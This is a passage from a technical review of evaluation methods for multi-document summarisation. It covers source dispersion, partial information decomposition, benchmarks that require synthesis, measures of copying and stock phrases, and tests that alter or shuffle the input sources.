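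A separate experiment tested training directly. The researchers fine-tuned PRIMERA, a model designed for multi-document summarisation, on all the sources, on the single source with the highest coverage, or on the best two. Each version received the same kind of input in testing as in training. These are the ROUGE-2 scores:

| Dataset | All sources | Best one | Best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | 8.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
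| TAC | 10.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Multi-News | 19.4 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| WCEP-10 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 |

On Multi-News and WCEP-10, using one source worked as well as using all of them. On DUC, where the references are more dispersed, using one source lowered the score by 1.7 points, and adding a second recovered most of the loss.

But the researchers chose the sources by how much of the reference they covered, even at test time. This makes the method an oracle, like the closest-source rule among the trivial baselines. A system in ordinary use would have to find the best article itself, possibly by comparing them all. PRIMERA gained 4.4 points on TAC when given only one of the ten sources, even though TAC references are more dispersed than those of Multi-News. This suggests how much the oracle may help. Chance may also have contributed to the gain, since TAC has only 182 topics in total.

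The experiment therefore shows that one well-chosen article contains enough to earn the usual score on Multi-News, but not that a system could find that article without reading the others. To test that, researchers would have to choose the source without looking at the reference summary, or delete sources from the input of a system already trained on all of them.

### Why the measure fails on medical reviews

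Wolhandler and colleagues also tried the measure on MS^2 and judged the results unreliable, for two reasons. The first is vocabulary. SuperPAL failed to match a statement about a "quadriceps tendon graft" with one about a "QT autograft" until the researchers spelled out the abbreviation. A model trained on medical text might solve this problem.

The second, more fundamental reason is that the measure rests on the assumption that each proposition in a summary follows from a proposition in at least one source. News summaries mostly meet this condition, but a medical conclusion may follow only from several studies together. In the lung cancer review, no single trial could support the statement that the trials disagree about chemotherapy.

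The formula handles such statements badly. Suppose a summary has ten propositions, of which nine describe one trial and the tenth reports that the trials conflict. Only the tenth required synthesis, but it matches nothing in any source, so the formula leaves it out. The one trial then covers all nine remaining propositions, and the dispersion score is 0.

Dispersion can also understate how many documents a summary needs. If a review concludes that a drug reduces pain, and one favourable trial reports the same, the software will count that trial as covering the conclusion, even though the reviewers needed all the trials to reach it. Dispersion measures which documents a writer could have taken a statement from, and in medicine these may differ from the evidence that justifies it.

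### Separating shared information from joint information

Information theory offers a way to define what several sources reveal only in combination. Mascarell, L'Homme and El Helou (2024), in *Which Information Matters?*, applied a technique called partial information decomposition to human-written summaries. It divides the information that a set of sources provides about a summary into several components:

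- *redundancy*, which every source provides
- *unique* information, which a particular source provides beyond the redundancy
- *union*, which the sources provide when taken individually
- *synergy*, which appears only when they are taken jointly

In their example, one source says that kimchi is fermented cabbage and another says that fermented foods are rich in probiotics. A summary can combine the two and describe kimchi as rich in probiotics, which neither source states. The dispersion measure does not detect this kind of inference, called synergy, in medical reviews.

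To calculate the components, Mascarell and colleagues needed to know how much a source sentence $d$ reveals about a summary sentence $s$. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable the two sentences are together and separately:

$$pmi(s; d) = \log \frac{p(s, d)}{p(s)\,p(d)}$$

The value is positive when the sentences are more likely to occur together than by chance. Averaging over all pairs, weighted by their probability, gives the total information $I(S; \mathcal{X})$ that the sources $\mathcal{X}$ provide about the summary $S$. Synergy is the part of this total that the union doesn't account for:

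$$\text{synergy} = I(S; \mathcal{X}) - I_{\cup}$$

They analysed samples from Multi-News, WCEP, DUC 2004 and WikiNewsSum, a collection of Wikinews articles with the reports they cite. In all four datasets, synergy was 0.0 and the union was 1.0. At face value, nothing in these summaries requires reading sources together.

That conclusion depends on whether the method can detect synergy at all. The researchers tested this on MultiRC, a set of reading questions whose correct answers depend on several sentences. They treated each of those sentences as a source and the question with its answer as the summary. Synergy was 0.28 for correct answers, 0.26 for incorrect ones and 0.24 for questions and answers taken from a different paragraph, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. The method therefore gives almost as high a score when there is nothing to combine.

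One likely cause is the calculation itself, which compares a summary sentence with only one source sentence at a time. In the kimchi example, it would score the conclusion against each premise separately, but the inference requires both. The zero for news is consistent with the low dispersion scores but adds little evidence that synthesis is absent.

WCEP had the lowest redundancy of the four datasets (0.29, compared with 0.48 for Multi-News), although the dispersion scores indicate that one WCEP-10 article usually covers the whole summary. The way its creators built the dataset can explain both results. WCEP summaries cite only 1.2 articles on average, and the creators added related articles from a web archive. One article can contain the entire summary while some of the added ones contain little of it, so *every* source shares only a small amount of information.

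### Datasets built to need several sources

Since 2025, several research groups have built datasets that should require more than one document. Most use questions with short answers, because it is easier to check whether one document supports a short answer than whether it supports a whole summary.

To build *MDBench*, Peper, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started from tables. GPT-4o edited each table so that answering a question would require several rows, then wrote a separate document for each row. One of the examples that guided the edits asks which territory had the most film showings. The original table lists 200 for Turkey and 600 for Belgium. An added row gives Turkey another 500 on a different date, so the answer changes from Belgium to Turkey. A system that stops at the first document about Turkey will wrongly answer Belgium. The best models tested got about 62% of answers exactly right.

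Other groups filtered existing material. *WildGraphBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took Wikipedia statements that cite at least two references and used an LLM judge to discard any that a single reference fully supported, which left 191 questions. All eight search-based systems tested did worse on these than on questions with one reference, and the best accuracy was 47.6% compared with 71.5%. The gap includes failures to find the right pages as well as failures to combine them.

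The same difficulty affects *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 120 tasks whose answers come from calculations or comparisons across an average of 4.2 web pages, so no page states the answer. The best system tested, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 8.97 out of 100.

Training data can also be designed to require more than one document. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a set of 3,521 questions about facts that no document states directly, such as which of several players was youngest when they first won a championship. A model has to work out each player's age from one document and then compare the players.

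Longer answers are harder to build in this way. For *MSRS* (2025), Phanse, Zhou and colleagues created two collections with summaries of several hundred tokens or less. One splits science fiction stories into chapters and asks questions that span them. The other groups similar questions about different meetings, and a language model merges the existing answers into one reference. The researchers then checked whether the most relevant document was enough by itself. Here GPT-4o chose the document by its relevance to the question, without the reference, which avoids the weakness of the PRIMERA experiment. These are the results when GPT-4o also wrote the summaries:

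| Input | Stories: LLM judge | Stories: ROUGE-2 | Meetings: LLM judge | Meetings: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 37.6 | 6.7 | 39.5 | 7.7 |
| Most relevant document | 57.0 | 9.1 | 49.1 | 9.7 |
| All relevant documents | 68.2 | 10.7 | 53.7 | 10.6 |

The extra documents help, but a single document provides about two-thirds of the improvement in the judge's score on both collections. ROUGE scores may not reflect the difference. When DeepSeek-V3 summarised the meetings, its ROUGE-2 score was 10.24 with one document and 10.29 with all of them, while the judge's score rose from 49.7 to 53.5.

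A dataset can also require several documents without requiring synthesis. Because the meeting references merge separate answers, a system could do well by summarising each meeting and joining the results, without comparing the meetings. *VNU-Bench* (2026), a test on news videos, comes closer to requiring synthesis because, for one type of question, the correct option has to describe both where the reports agree and where they differ.

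Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test than proposition matching for medicine in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome differs between two treatments, and the possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and recorded how often its answer matched the review's. If no single study leads to the review's answer, a model can't reach that answer by copying a finding from one study.

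DeepSeek V3 then answered the questions with all the relevant studies available. It was right on 92% of the questions where every study alone had led to the review's answer, and on 41% of those where none had. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time, so the model may sometimes have combined the evidence successfully.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the same model sorted the questions and answered them. If DeepSeek V3 misreads a study, the question can end up in the "none" group even though the study states the answer, and the model is then likely to misread it again. Some questions also have only one relevant study, so they don't require synthesis. Leaving those questions out, and sorting the rest by hand or with a different model, would give a cleaner measure of how much harder synthesis is.

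## Measuring what a summary copies

The next check is to compare a system's summaries with every text it could have copied from, because even a dataset that requires several sources cannot show what the system did with them.

### Coverage, density and new n-grams

The usual measures come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which presents a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries by the outlets' own staff. The procedure starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest sequence of words from that point that also appears in the source. It records that sequence as a copied *fragment* and continues from the next word. If nothing matches, it marks the word as new and moves on by one.

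*Coverage* is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. *Density* is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. If the summary has $|S|$ words and each fragment $f$ has $|f|$ words, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad\quad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

A third measure, which See and colleagues had used a year earlier, is the share of *new n-grams*, those in the summary that appear nowhere in the source.

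Two 20-word summaries can each take 16 words from the source, one copying them as a single unbroken run and the other picking words that are never adjacent there.

| Measure | One run of 16 words | 16 scattered words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16/20 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Density | 16²/20 = 12.8 | (16 × 1²)/20 = 0.8 |
| New single words | 4/20 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| New word pairs | 4/19 = 21% | 19/19 = 100% |

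Coverage cannot distinguish a lifted passage from a new sentence that uses the source's vocabulary, but density and new word pairs can.

Length affects these measures too. A summary copied in one piece has a density equal to its word count, so a 100-word copy scores five times as high as a 20-word one. Coverage rises with the amount of source text, because a word such as "patients" counts as copied if it occurs anywhere in the source. With 23 studies in an average MS^2 review, many common words will match by chance. Definitions also vary. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), which applies these measures to machine-written biomedical abstracts, describes density as the average fragment length. For a 10-word summary with fragments of three and four words, that average is 3.5, while the formula above gives 2.5.

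People also copy when they summarise, so the results need a human baseline. Grusky and colleagues found higher coverage and density in the human-written CNN/Daily Mail references than in any other dataset or publication they examined. Even so, those references reproduced whole article sentences only 1.3% of the time, compared with 35% for See and colleagues' best network. Their simplest network, which had no copying mechanism, wrote more new n-grams than the best one, but many were mistakes, so a high share of new n-grams can mean either good paraphrasing or frequent errors. In a story about Nigeria's new president, for example, the simplest network replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize", producing the phrase "destabilize nigeria's economy".

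### Three places to copy from

A system can take its wording from the sources, from the question or background text, or from the summaries it was trained on. Suppose a system writes this about the migraine drug: "there is insufficient evidence to support the use of the drug in adults with migraine". The first nine words are a stock phrase from medical reviews. The other six all appear in the question, "the effect of the drug on pain in adults with migraine", so the system could have written the sentence without using any of the trials.

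Comparing the summary only with the trials would not detect this. Unless a trial report used the stock phrase, most of the phrase's n-grams would count as new and the summary would look original. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* takes a higher share of new n-grams to indicate "greater abstractive synthesis", but this sentence would have a high share without any synthesis.

An evaluator therefore needs to check for matches in each of the three sources separately. A phrase such as "adults with migraine" probably occurs in both the question and the trial reports, so a match doesn't show which one the system copied. Long phrases that occur in only one source are more informative. Medical systems copy from the background text and sometimes from a single study, though Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the copying from single studies.

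Checking the third origin requires the training summaries, which outsiders may not have. But a system that relies on stock phrases will use the same ones for unrelated inputs, so an evaluator can detect this from the system's outputs alone.

### Phrases that recur across summaries

Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, call an n-gram of four or more words *repeating* if it occurs in at least two summaries in a dataset. A system's self-repetition score is the share of its summaries that contain at least one repeating n-gram. They trained three models on each of five datasets and compared them with human writers:

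| Dataset | Human | BART | T5 | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| XSum (news) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Scientific papers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medical reviews | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The systems repeated themselves more than people did on news and medical reviews. However, the score is coarse, because a summary counts if it shares a single four-word phrase, such as "in the treatment of", and a match is more likely in a larger test set. Longer repeated phrases don't change the result, because each contains a repeated four-word phrase. On scientific papers, almost every human summary already counts, so the score can't show whether systems repeat themselves more than people do.

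Wang and colleagues dealt with this by looking at longer phrases in the outputs of systems from the 2022 competition on Cochrane reviews. The rate of repeated 10-grams was negligible in the human-written summaries but exceeded 80% in some systems' outputs. Some 7-grams appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries.

They then traced where the phrases came from. Up to 90% of the long repeated n-grams also occurred in the training summaries, and almost none occurred in the input documents. The phrases also appeared far more often in the systems' output than in the training summaries, up to 500 times as often.

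One likely reason is that a system favours the most probable wording. Suppose reviewers express a conclusion in many ways, and the most common wording accounts for 5% of cases. A system that always chooses the most probable wording will use it every time it reaches that conclusion, 20 times as often as the reviewers do. The same tendency can affect the conclusion itself. When a system can't clearly determine what the trials show, it may choose the finding that is most common in its training data.

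Some overlap with training summaries is normal. *What is this Article about?* (2019) reports the share of n-grams in human-written test summaries that also occur in training summaries. For XSum, the share was almost 0% for phrases longer than ten words. For the more formulaic part of Newsroom, it was over 4% for phrases of 10 to 15 words. One summary there describes a collection of "articles, videos, photos, and quotes" about *The Exorcist*, wording that could apply to any film. These percentages cover all n-grams, so they are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 90%, which covers only repeated ones.

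Stock phrases are easier to recognise when a system is trained on one kind of text and tested on another. Salkar and colleagues used a BART model trained on scientific papers to summarise CNN/Daily Mail news articles. The phrase "this paper reports the results of an investigation" appeared in 143 of the 11,490 summaries, including one about the killer of a schoolgirl.

Some stock phrases do not come from the training summaries. A Pegasus model trained and tested on CNN/Daily Mail wrote "click here for all the latest transfer news" in 73 summaries, although the phrase occurs in neither the training nor the test set. Salkar and colleagues suspect that such text comes from *pre-training*, the earlier stage when a model learns from a large general collection of text. A phrase's absence from the training summaries therefore does not prove that the system composed it for the document being summarised.

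### When the phrase carries a finding

Repetition does little harm if the phrase is only a way of introducing the subject. In medical reviews, however, most of the long repeated phrases state the direction or strength of an effect. The table shows the most frequent 8-gram in each system's summaries, with the system's rank when human annotators checked whether its effect direction agreed with the reference:

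| Writer | Most frequent 8-gram | Share of summaries | Rank on effect direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | "the conclusions of the review once assessed." | 1.5% | n/a |
| LED-base-16k | "there is insufficient evidence to support or refute" | 9.4% | 1 |
| ITTC-1 | "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" | 18.7% | 3 |
| BART-large | same as ITTC-1 | 22.8% | 2 |
| SciSpace | same as ITTC-1 | 55.5% | 4 |
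| BART (baseline) | "there is insufficient evidence from randomised controlled trials" | 59.1% | 5 |
| ITTC-2 | same as ITTC-1 | 65.1% | 6 |

The more often a system repeated its most common phrase, the worse it ranked at matching the effect direction, with ITTC-1 and BART-large the only exceptions. ITTC-2 came last on effect direction but first on ROUGE. Six systems are too few to prove that the repeated phrases caused the errors, and the ranks do not show how far apart the systems were.

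"Insufficient evidence" means that the trials cannot settle the question, which is different from finding that the treatment has no effect. A doctor who reads it about a treatment with good evidence may decide against using that treatment. Reviewers often reach this conclusion, so a system that ignores the trials will sometimes be right when it uses the phrase. An evaluator can check whether the phrase is informative by sorting the cases by the reference's finding. If it is as common where the reference reports a clear benefit as where the reference reports insufficient evidence, readers can learn nothing about the trials from it.

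Salkar and colleagues found the same kind of phrase in summaries of scientific papers. In one set of 6,440 summaries, 1,086 contained the phrase "however, there is insufficient evidence to". In one summary of a physics paper, the phrase was followed by "support or refute the use of lattice simulations".

### Whether copying makes summaries more faithful

Copying from the source is useful because it usually keeps statements true. A summary is *faithful* if everything in it follows from the source. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a factuality metric based on questions and answers, reports that factual errors became more frequent as systems moved further from the source's wording. A system can therefore become more faithful simply by copying more.

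Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to separate faithfulness from extractiveness. They used Gigaword, a dataset for generating news headlines from the first sentence of an article. They divided the training examples into four groups according to the coverage of the human-written headlines, then trained a separate BART model on each group. Annotators judged 200 headlines from each model, with three judgements per headline.

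The models' coverage was 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%, from the group with the least copying to the group with the most. In the same order, their headlines were judged faithful 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of the time. None of these models used a special technique to avoid errors, so their results form a control curve, which shows how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's advantage over this curve its *effective faithfulness*.

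They then placed other systems on the curve. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict, and DAE trains only on the words that a factuality model accepts. The last column below estimates the control by drawing straight lines between the four models:

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
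| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE both improved on ordinary BART by at least three points, but neither beat the control. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements came mainly from copying, but the numbers do not fully support this. Along the control curve, Loss Truncation's extra copying would add only about 0.6 points, whereas the system improved by 3.8. Much of that improvement came from closing the gap between ordinary BART and the control, which extra copying does not explain. With 200 headlines per system, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. The experiment does show that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system copied.

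Automatic scores have the same problem. Ladhak and colleagues tested three factuality metrics on Gigaword, and all three gave higher scores to models with higher coverage. The effect was stronger with the Supreme Court briefs, where a randomly copied sentence scored higher on SummaC than the lawyers' own headings.

The trade-off can be avoided. The selector in the table takes the headlines from the four control models and uses a trained classifier to choose the one with the least copying that still seems faithful. It copied much less than ordinary BART and was about as faithful. When the researchers chose headlines using the annotators' judgements instead of the classifier, annotators judged the chosen headlines faithful 98% of the time, and coverage was only 64%. So for almost every article, at least one of the four models had written an acceptable headline.

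Copying does not guarantee accuracy either, because a system can join accurate fragments into a false statement. One of See and colleagues' networks generated the claim that Nigeria's new president planned to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". The article reported his plan to fight corruption throughout the country and, separately, his promise to curb violence in the northeast. When there are several sources, even an accurate copy can mislead, as it would for the lung cancer trials.

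Researchers still accept more copying in return for fewer errors. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that makes Llama, a family of language models from Meta, reuse more of the source's wording. The method reduced the number of new n-grams in summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, but a slightly larger share of those that remained also appeared in the references. That share is useful alongside the count of new n-grams because an invented detail is unlikely to match the reference, though it also penalises good paraphrases that the reference does not use.

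### Copying by large language models

Large language models paraphrase fluently, but some reuse more of their sources' wording than people do. Lyu and Ke (*Not too long do read*, 2025) collected short descriptions of biomedical papers that researchers had written in annotated bibliographies. For each of the 35,621 descriptions, they gave five open-weight models the paper's abstract and asked for a summary about as long as the description. On average, 46% of the words in the human descriptions were new, compared with 33% to 40% in the models' summaries. Of the three-word sequences, 95% were new in the human descriptions and 88% to 93% in the models' summaries.

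Most of the models wrote far more than the requested length, which complicates the comparison. Gemma 3 was an exception, averaging 29 words against the researchers' 25, but only 35% of its words were new. The researchers could draw on the whole paper, which may explain part of the remaining gap, because a word from the body counted as new if it was not in the abstract. Lyu and Ke turned off the reasoning mode of three models and tested no proprietary ones, so their results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

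*SCURank* (2026) reports that small models that learn from larger ones copy more than either large language models or people do, with higher coverage and density on CNN/Daily Mail. Training the small models on summaries from several large models, which word the same content differently, narrowed the gap.

A model can also copy from its prompt if the prompt contains example summaries. Lyu and Ke included five examples and measured the share of three-word sequences in each output that also appeared in them. Depending on the model, between 87% and 96% of summaries had no sequences in common with the examples, and no more than about 1% had over a tenth in common. At the extreme, every three-word sequence in one DeepSeek-R1 summary came from the examples. An average would hide such a failure, so evaluators should also look at the highest values.

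Models may also remember existing summaries of well-known works. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared nine language models' 5,400 summaries of 150 novels with the Wikipedia summaries of the same books. The overlap in wording was marginal, which is evidence against word-for-word copying from Wikipedia, but it does not rule out that a model remembered the plot and reworded it.

Evidence on whether language models repeat themselves across outputs more than people do is mixed. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies that found model writing more repetitive than human writing, but these concern generated text in general. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) calculated a logarithmic version of the self-repetition score for summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail news articles. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.91 and averaged 55 words, while the human-written references scored 3.84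 and averaged 52 words. Mistral's summaries scored 4.69, but they averaged 115 words, and longer texts have more phrases to repeat. The study therefore recommends always reporting length with such scores.

Systems can also reuse sentence patterns with different words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for frequently repeated sequences, which they call templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The table compares GPT-4o with the human-written references, using templates of six words:

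| Dataset | Summaries with a template: GPT-4o | Summaries with a template: human | Templates per word: GPT-4o | Templates per word: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.2% | 46.4% | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| News | 91.0% | 36.0% | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Cochrane reviews | 95.7% | 83.3% | 0.011 | 0.049 |

On all three datasets, GPT-4o's summaries were more likely than human-written ones to contain a template. But per word, GPT-4o used templates twice as often as people on news, about equally often on film reviews, and less than a quarter as often on Cochrane reviews.

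Even when Shaib and colleagues made word choice more random in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, 96% to 98% of its film summaries still contained a template. About 75% of the model's templates occurred in the pre-training data they searched, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. Templates are weaker evidence of a shortcut than repeated wording, because sentences with opposite meanings can share one, as "the drug reduces pain" and "the drug worsens pain" do.

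## Changing the inputs and watching the summary

To test whether a summary's conclusion depends on the sources, an evaluator can alter the sources, run the system again and compare the summaries. Matching phrases can show where a summary's wording came from, but it can't test this dependence, because a system may write an original sentence that it would have written about any set of trials.

The evaluator needs to know how each change to the input should affect the summary. Reordering the trials should not affect its content, but deleting some of them can change what it should say. Suppose most trials found that a drug reduces migraine pain and a few found that the drug worsens it. If the evaluator deletes the favourable trials, a correct summary has to report that the drug worsens pain.

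ROUGE is a poor guide to whether a summary changed to match the edited inputs, because the reference summary still describes the original trials. It would score a system lower for correctly changing "reduces" to "worsens" and higher for ignoring a deletion from the input. The evaluator therefore has to check the summary's conclusion directly.

### Adding, deleting and replacing sources

In *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, Giorgi and colleagues imitated the mistakes that a search engine makes when it gathers documents for a summariser:

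| Alteration | Change to the sources | What a correct summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Irrelevant documents join the relevant ones | Stay the same |
| Deletion | Some documents disappear | Lose what only they reported |
| Replacement | Irrelevant documents take the place of relevant ones | Lose what only the missing ones reported |
| Duplication | Some documents appear more than once | Stay the same |
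| Sorting | The order changes | Stay the same |
| Back-translation | Software translates some documents into Danish and back | Stay the same |

The researchers used back-translation as a control to show how much small changes in wording matter. They applied every alteration except sorting to a growing share of the documents, chosen either at random or by similarity to the reference. The second method imitates a strong search engine. When deleting documents by similarity, for example, they removed the sources least like the reference first.

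Duplicates and back-translation had little effect, as they should. Deleting even a few sources at random lowered the scores considerably. But deleting the sources least like the reference made surprisingly little difference until more than 60% of them were gone.

Giorgi and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The systems may use only a few of their sources, or the references may cover only a little of what the sources contain. The dispersion scores support the second explanation for news, since deleting 60% of an average Multi-News topic leaves about one article, and one well-chosen article is usually nearly enough to cover the reference.

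If a system's score stays level when an evaluator deletes some of its sources, the system may be using only a few sources, or it may be using them all while the reference summary does not. The evaluator could tell which by comparing the system's summaries from before and after the deletion. The text should stay almost the same in the first case and change in the second.

The results with a real search engine are more worrying for medicine. On MS^2, only 16% of the studies the search engine supplied belonged to the review, and it missed 78% of the studies that did, yet the system's average ROUGE fell by only 0.14 points. On Multi-News, where the search engine found 82% of the right articles but also returned many irrelevant ones, a fine-tuned version of PRIMERA lost 7.39 points.

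Many of the wrong medical studies may have covered similar treatments and had similar results. The MS^2 system also received the correct background text throughout, and copying that text scores almost as well as summarising the studies. On Cochrane, which has no background text, BERTScore fell by 2.11 points, so the summaries had changed, but ROUGE fell by a statistically insignificant 0.28.

Stable scores are not always a good sign. When the researchers supplied about three retrieved articles per Multi-News topic, the fine-tuned PRIMERA lost 2.82 points, but a version with no training on that dataset lost only 0.09. That version had started 8 points lower, so its score had less room to fall.

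### Measuring the conclusion directly

In their 2023 study of synthesis, DeYoung and colleagues measured what each summary concluded. They treat synthesis as conveying an aggregate of some property over the sources, normally the weighted mean described earlier. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the sources' values, $G$ is the rule for combining them and $g(y)$ is the value that measuring software reads from the summary $y$, then a summary that synthesises its sources should satisfy

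$$g(y) \approx G(z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

For films, the property is the critics' opinion, and the aggregate is the share of positive reviews, which Rotten Tomatoes publishes as the film's "Tomatometer" score. The data include 9,095 films and 244,000 short reviews, about 27 per film. For medicine, the property is whether a treatment had a statistically significant effect. The roughly 2,600 Cochrane reviews cover 16,500 trials, and the correct answer comes from each review's *meta-analysis*, which pools the trials' results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

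The measurements depend on the accuracy of the software that makes them. For films, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to rate sentiment on a continuous scale. They checked it on the human-written summaries, where its ratings accounted for 69.7% of the variation in the Tomatometer scores (R² = 0.697). The remaining variation could come from BERT's mistakes or from summaries that did not fully convey the critics' opinion.

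The medical measure is much weaker. It uses RobotReviewer, existing software that classifies whether a text reports a significant effect. On human-written summaries, its output matched the meta-analysis 68.6% of the time. Between 65% and 69% of the reviews in each part of the dataset found no significant effect, so always predicting "no significant effect" would be right about as often. RobotReviewer does better on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, scoring 0.577 compared with about 0.4 for always predicting "no significant effect".

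Some of RobotReviewer's errors reflect cautious writing by the reviewers. In the review of ibuprofen for children with migraine, the meta-analysis found a significant difference, but the reviewers worded their conclusion cautiously, and RobotReviewer classified it as no significant difference.

The table shows the film results for five of the 15 systems. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers removed some of the reviews:

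| Writer | ROUGE-1 | R², all reviews | R², some reviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.166 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.262 | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.254 | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.122 | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| AceSum | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | n/a | 0.697 | n/a |

With all the reviews available, AceSum, a system designed to summarise opinions, had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 than GPT-4 but only a fifth of its R².

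GPT-4's lead over the human writers does not prove that it synthesises better than they do. Its summaries were longer, and the prompt asked for an "opinionated summary", which makes an opinion easier for BERT to detect.

On the medical reviews, GPT-4 had both the highest ROUGE-1 (0.273) and the highest macro-F1 (0.628), the measure of synthesis. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that its macro-F1 benefited from formulaic openings that state clearly whether the treatment works. Other systems ranked differently on the two measures. Flan-T5-XL had a higher ROUGE-1 than the much smaller Flan-T5-Small (0.268 versus 0.081) but a lower macro-F1 (0.487 versus 0.548).

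Accuracy can be misleading here too. The PlanSum system was right 68.3% of the time, nearly as often as the human-written summaries, but its macro-F1 was only 0.414. A system that reported no significant effect for every review would score about the same on both measures.

### Removing one side of the evidence

In the second film experiment, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, while keeping all the negative ones. They then did the reverse. After each deletion, they compared the sentiment of the new summary with that of the remaining reviews.

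GPT-4's R² fell from 0.808 to 0.457, well below PRIMERA's and Flan-T5-XL's. One explanation the researchers consider is that models memorised the original summaries during pre-training. GPT-4's prompt also named the film, so its summary could have reflected memorised information about the film's reception rather than the reviews supplied. Memorisation and use of the supplied reviews lead to the same opinion when the reviews are unaltered, so only altered inputs can distinguish them.

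QT's results fit this explanation, since it can only copy sentences from the reviews it receives and its R² rose slightly. But the researchers also suggest that losing strongly worded reviews may make the task harder. Using invented film titles, or leaving titles out, would help show how much GPT-4 relied on memory.

The other systems changed much less. Seven of the 15 had a slightly higher R² after the deletions. However, a system's summaries can correlate well with the reviews and still respond too weakly to them. Suppose the share of positive reviews falls from 80% to 40%, and the summary's sentiment falls only from 65% to 55%. If every film followed this pattern, the correlation would be perfect even though the summaries moved only a quarter as far as they should. DeYoung and colleagues plotted summary sentiment against review sentiment and found that the systems generally underreacted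 in this way. Many jumped between clearly positive and clearly negative summaries and missed smaller shifts in opinion.

The medical version is the stricter test because the correct answer reverses. The researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting evidence, ranked the trials by effect size, and removed enough from one end to make a significant meta-analysis result insignificant or the reverse. On these altered reviews, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.511. Some of these errors may come from RobotReviewer, which misreads many summaries. PlanSum had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, but its macro-F1 of 0.442 again suggests that it gave nearly the same answer every time.

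### Shuffling the sources

The two studies' findings on order seem to conflict. Giorgi and colleagues shuffled the sources at random, and separately sorted them by similarity to the reference. ROUGE changed significantly only on WCEP-10, where random order lowered the scores of the two systems they tested by 0.86 and 0.98 points. The articles in that dataset are partly sorted by relevance, so the systems may have learned to give more weight to the first ones, a shortcut that fails after shuffling. The researchers concluded that order made no difference on the other datasets.

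DeYoung and colleagues found that order did matter. They ran each trained system on every case in 100 random orders, and GPT-4 on 100 cases in ten orders each to limit the cost. The sentiment of the film summaries varied widely from one order to another. For medicine, they calculated the share $p$ of orders in which the summary reported a significant effect, and then its entropy:

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

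Entropy is 0 if the conclusion is the same in every order, 0.47 if it differs in 10 of 100 orders, and 1 if the orders split evenly. Most systems changed their conclusion on at least some reviews. Order doesn't affect QT, because of how it works, and barely affects PlanSum. GPT-4's conclusions varied less than those of most other systems.

Both findings can be true, because one study averaged a score over many cases and the other tracked the conclusion of each case. For example, if shuffling changes the conclusions of 200 out of 1,000 reviews, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the average ROUGE score stays the same.

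The average ROUGE score would barely move even if every change were for the worse. One wrong word in a 75-word conclusion lowers its score by about 1.3 points. If shuffling put one wrong word in 100 of the 1,000 conclusions, the average would fall by 0.13 points. On Cochrane, Giorgi and colleagues measured a fall of 0.41 points after random shuffling, and even that was not statistically significant, so their test could easily have missed a change that matters to readers.

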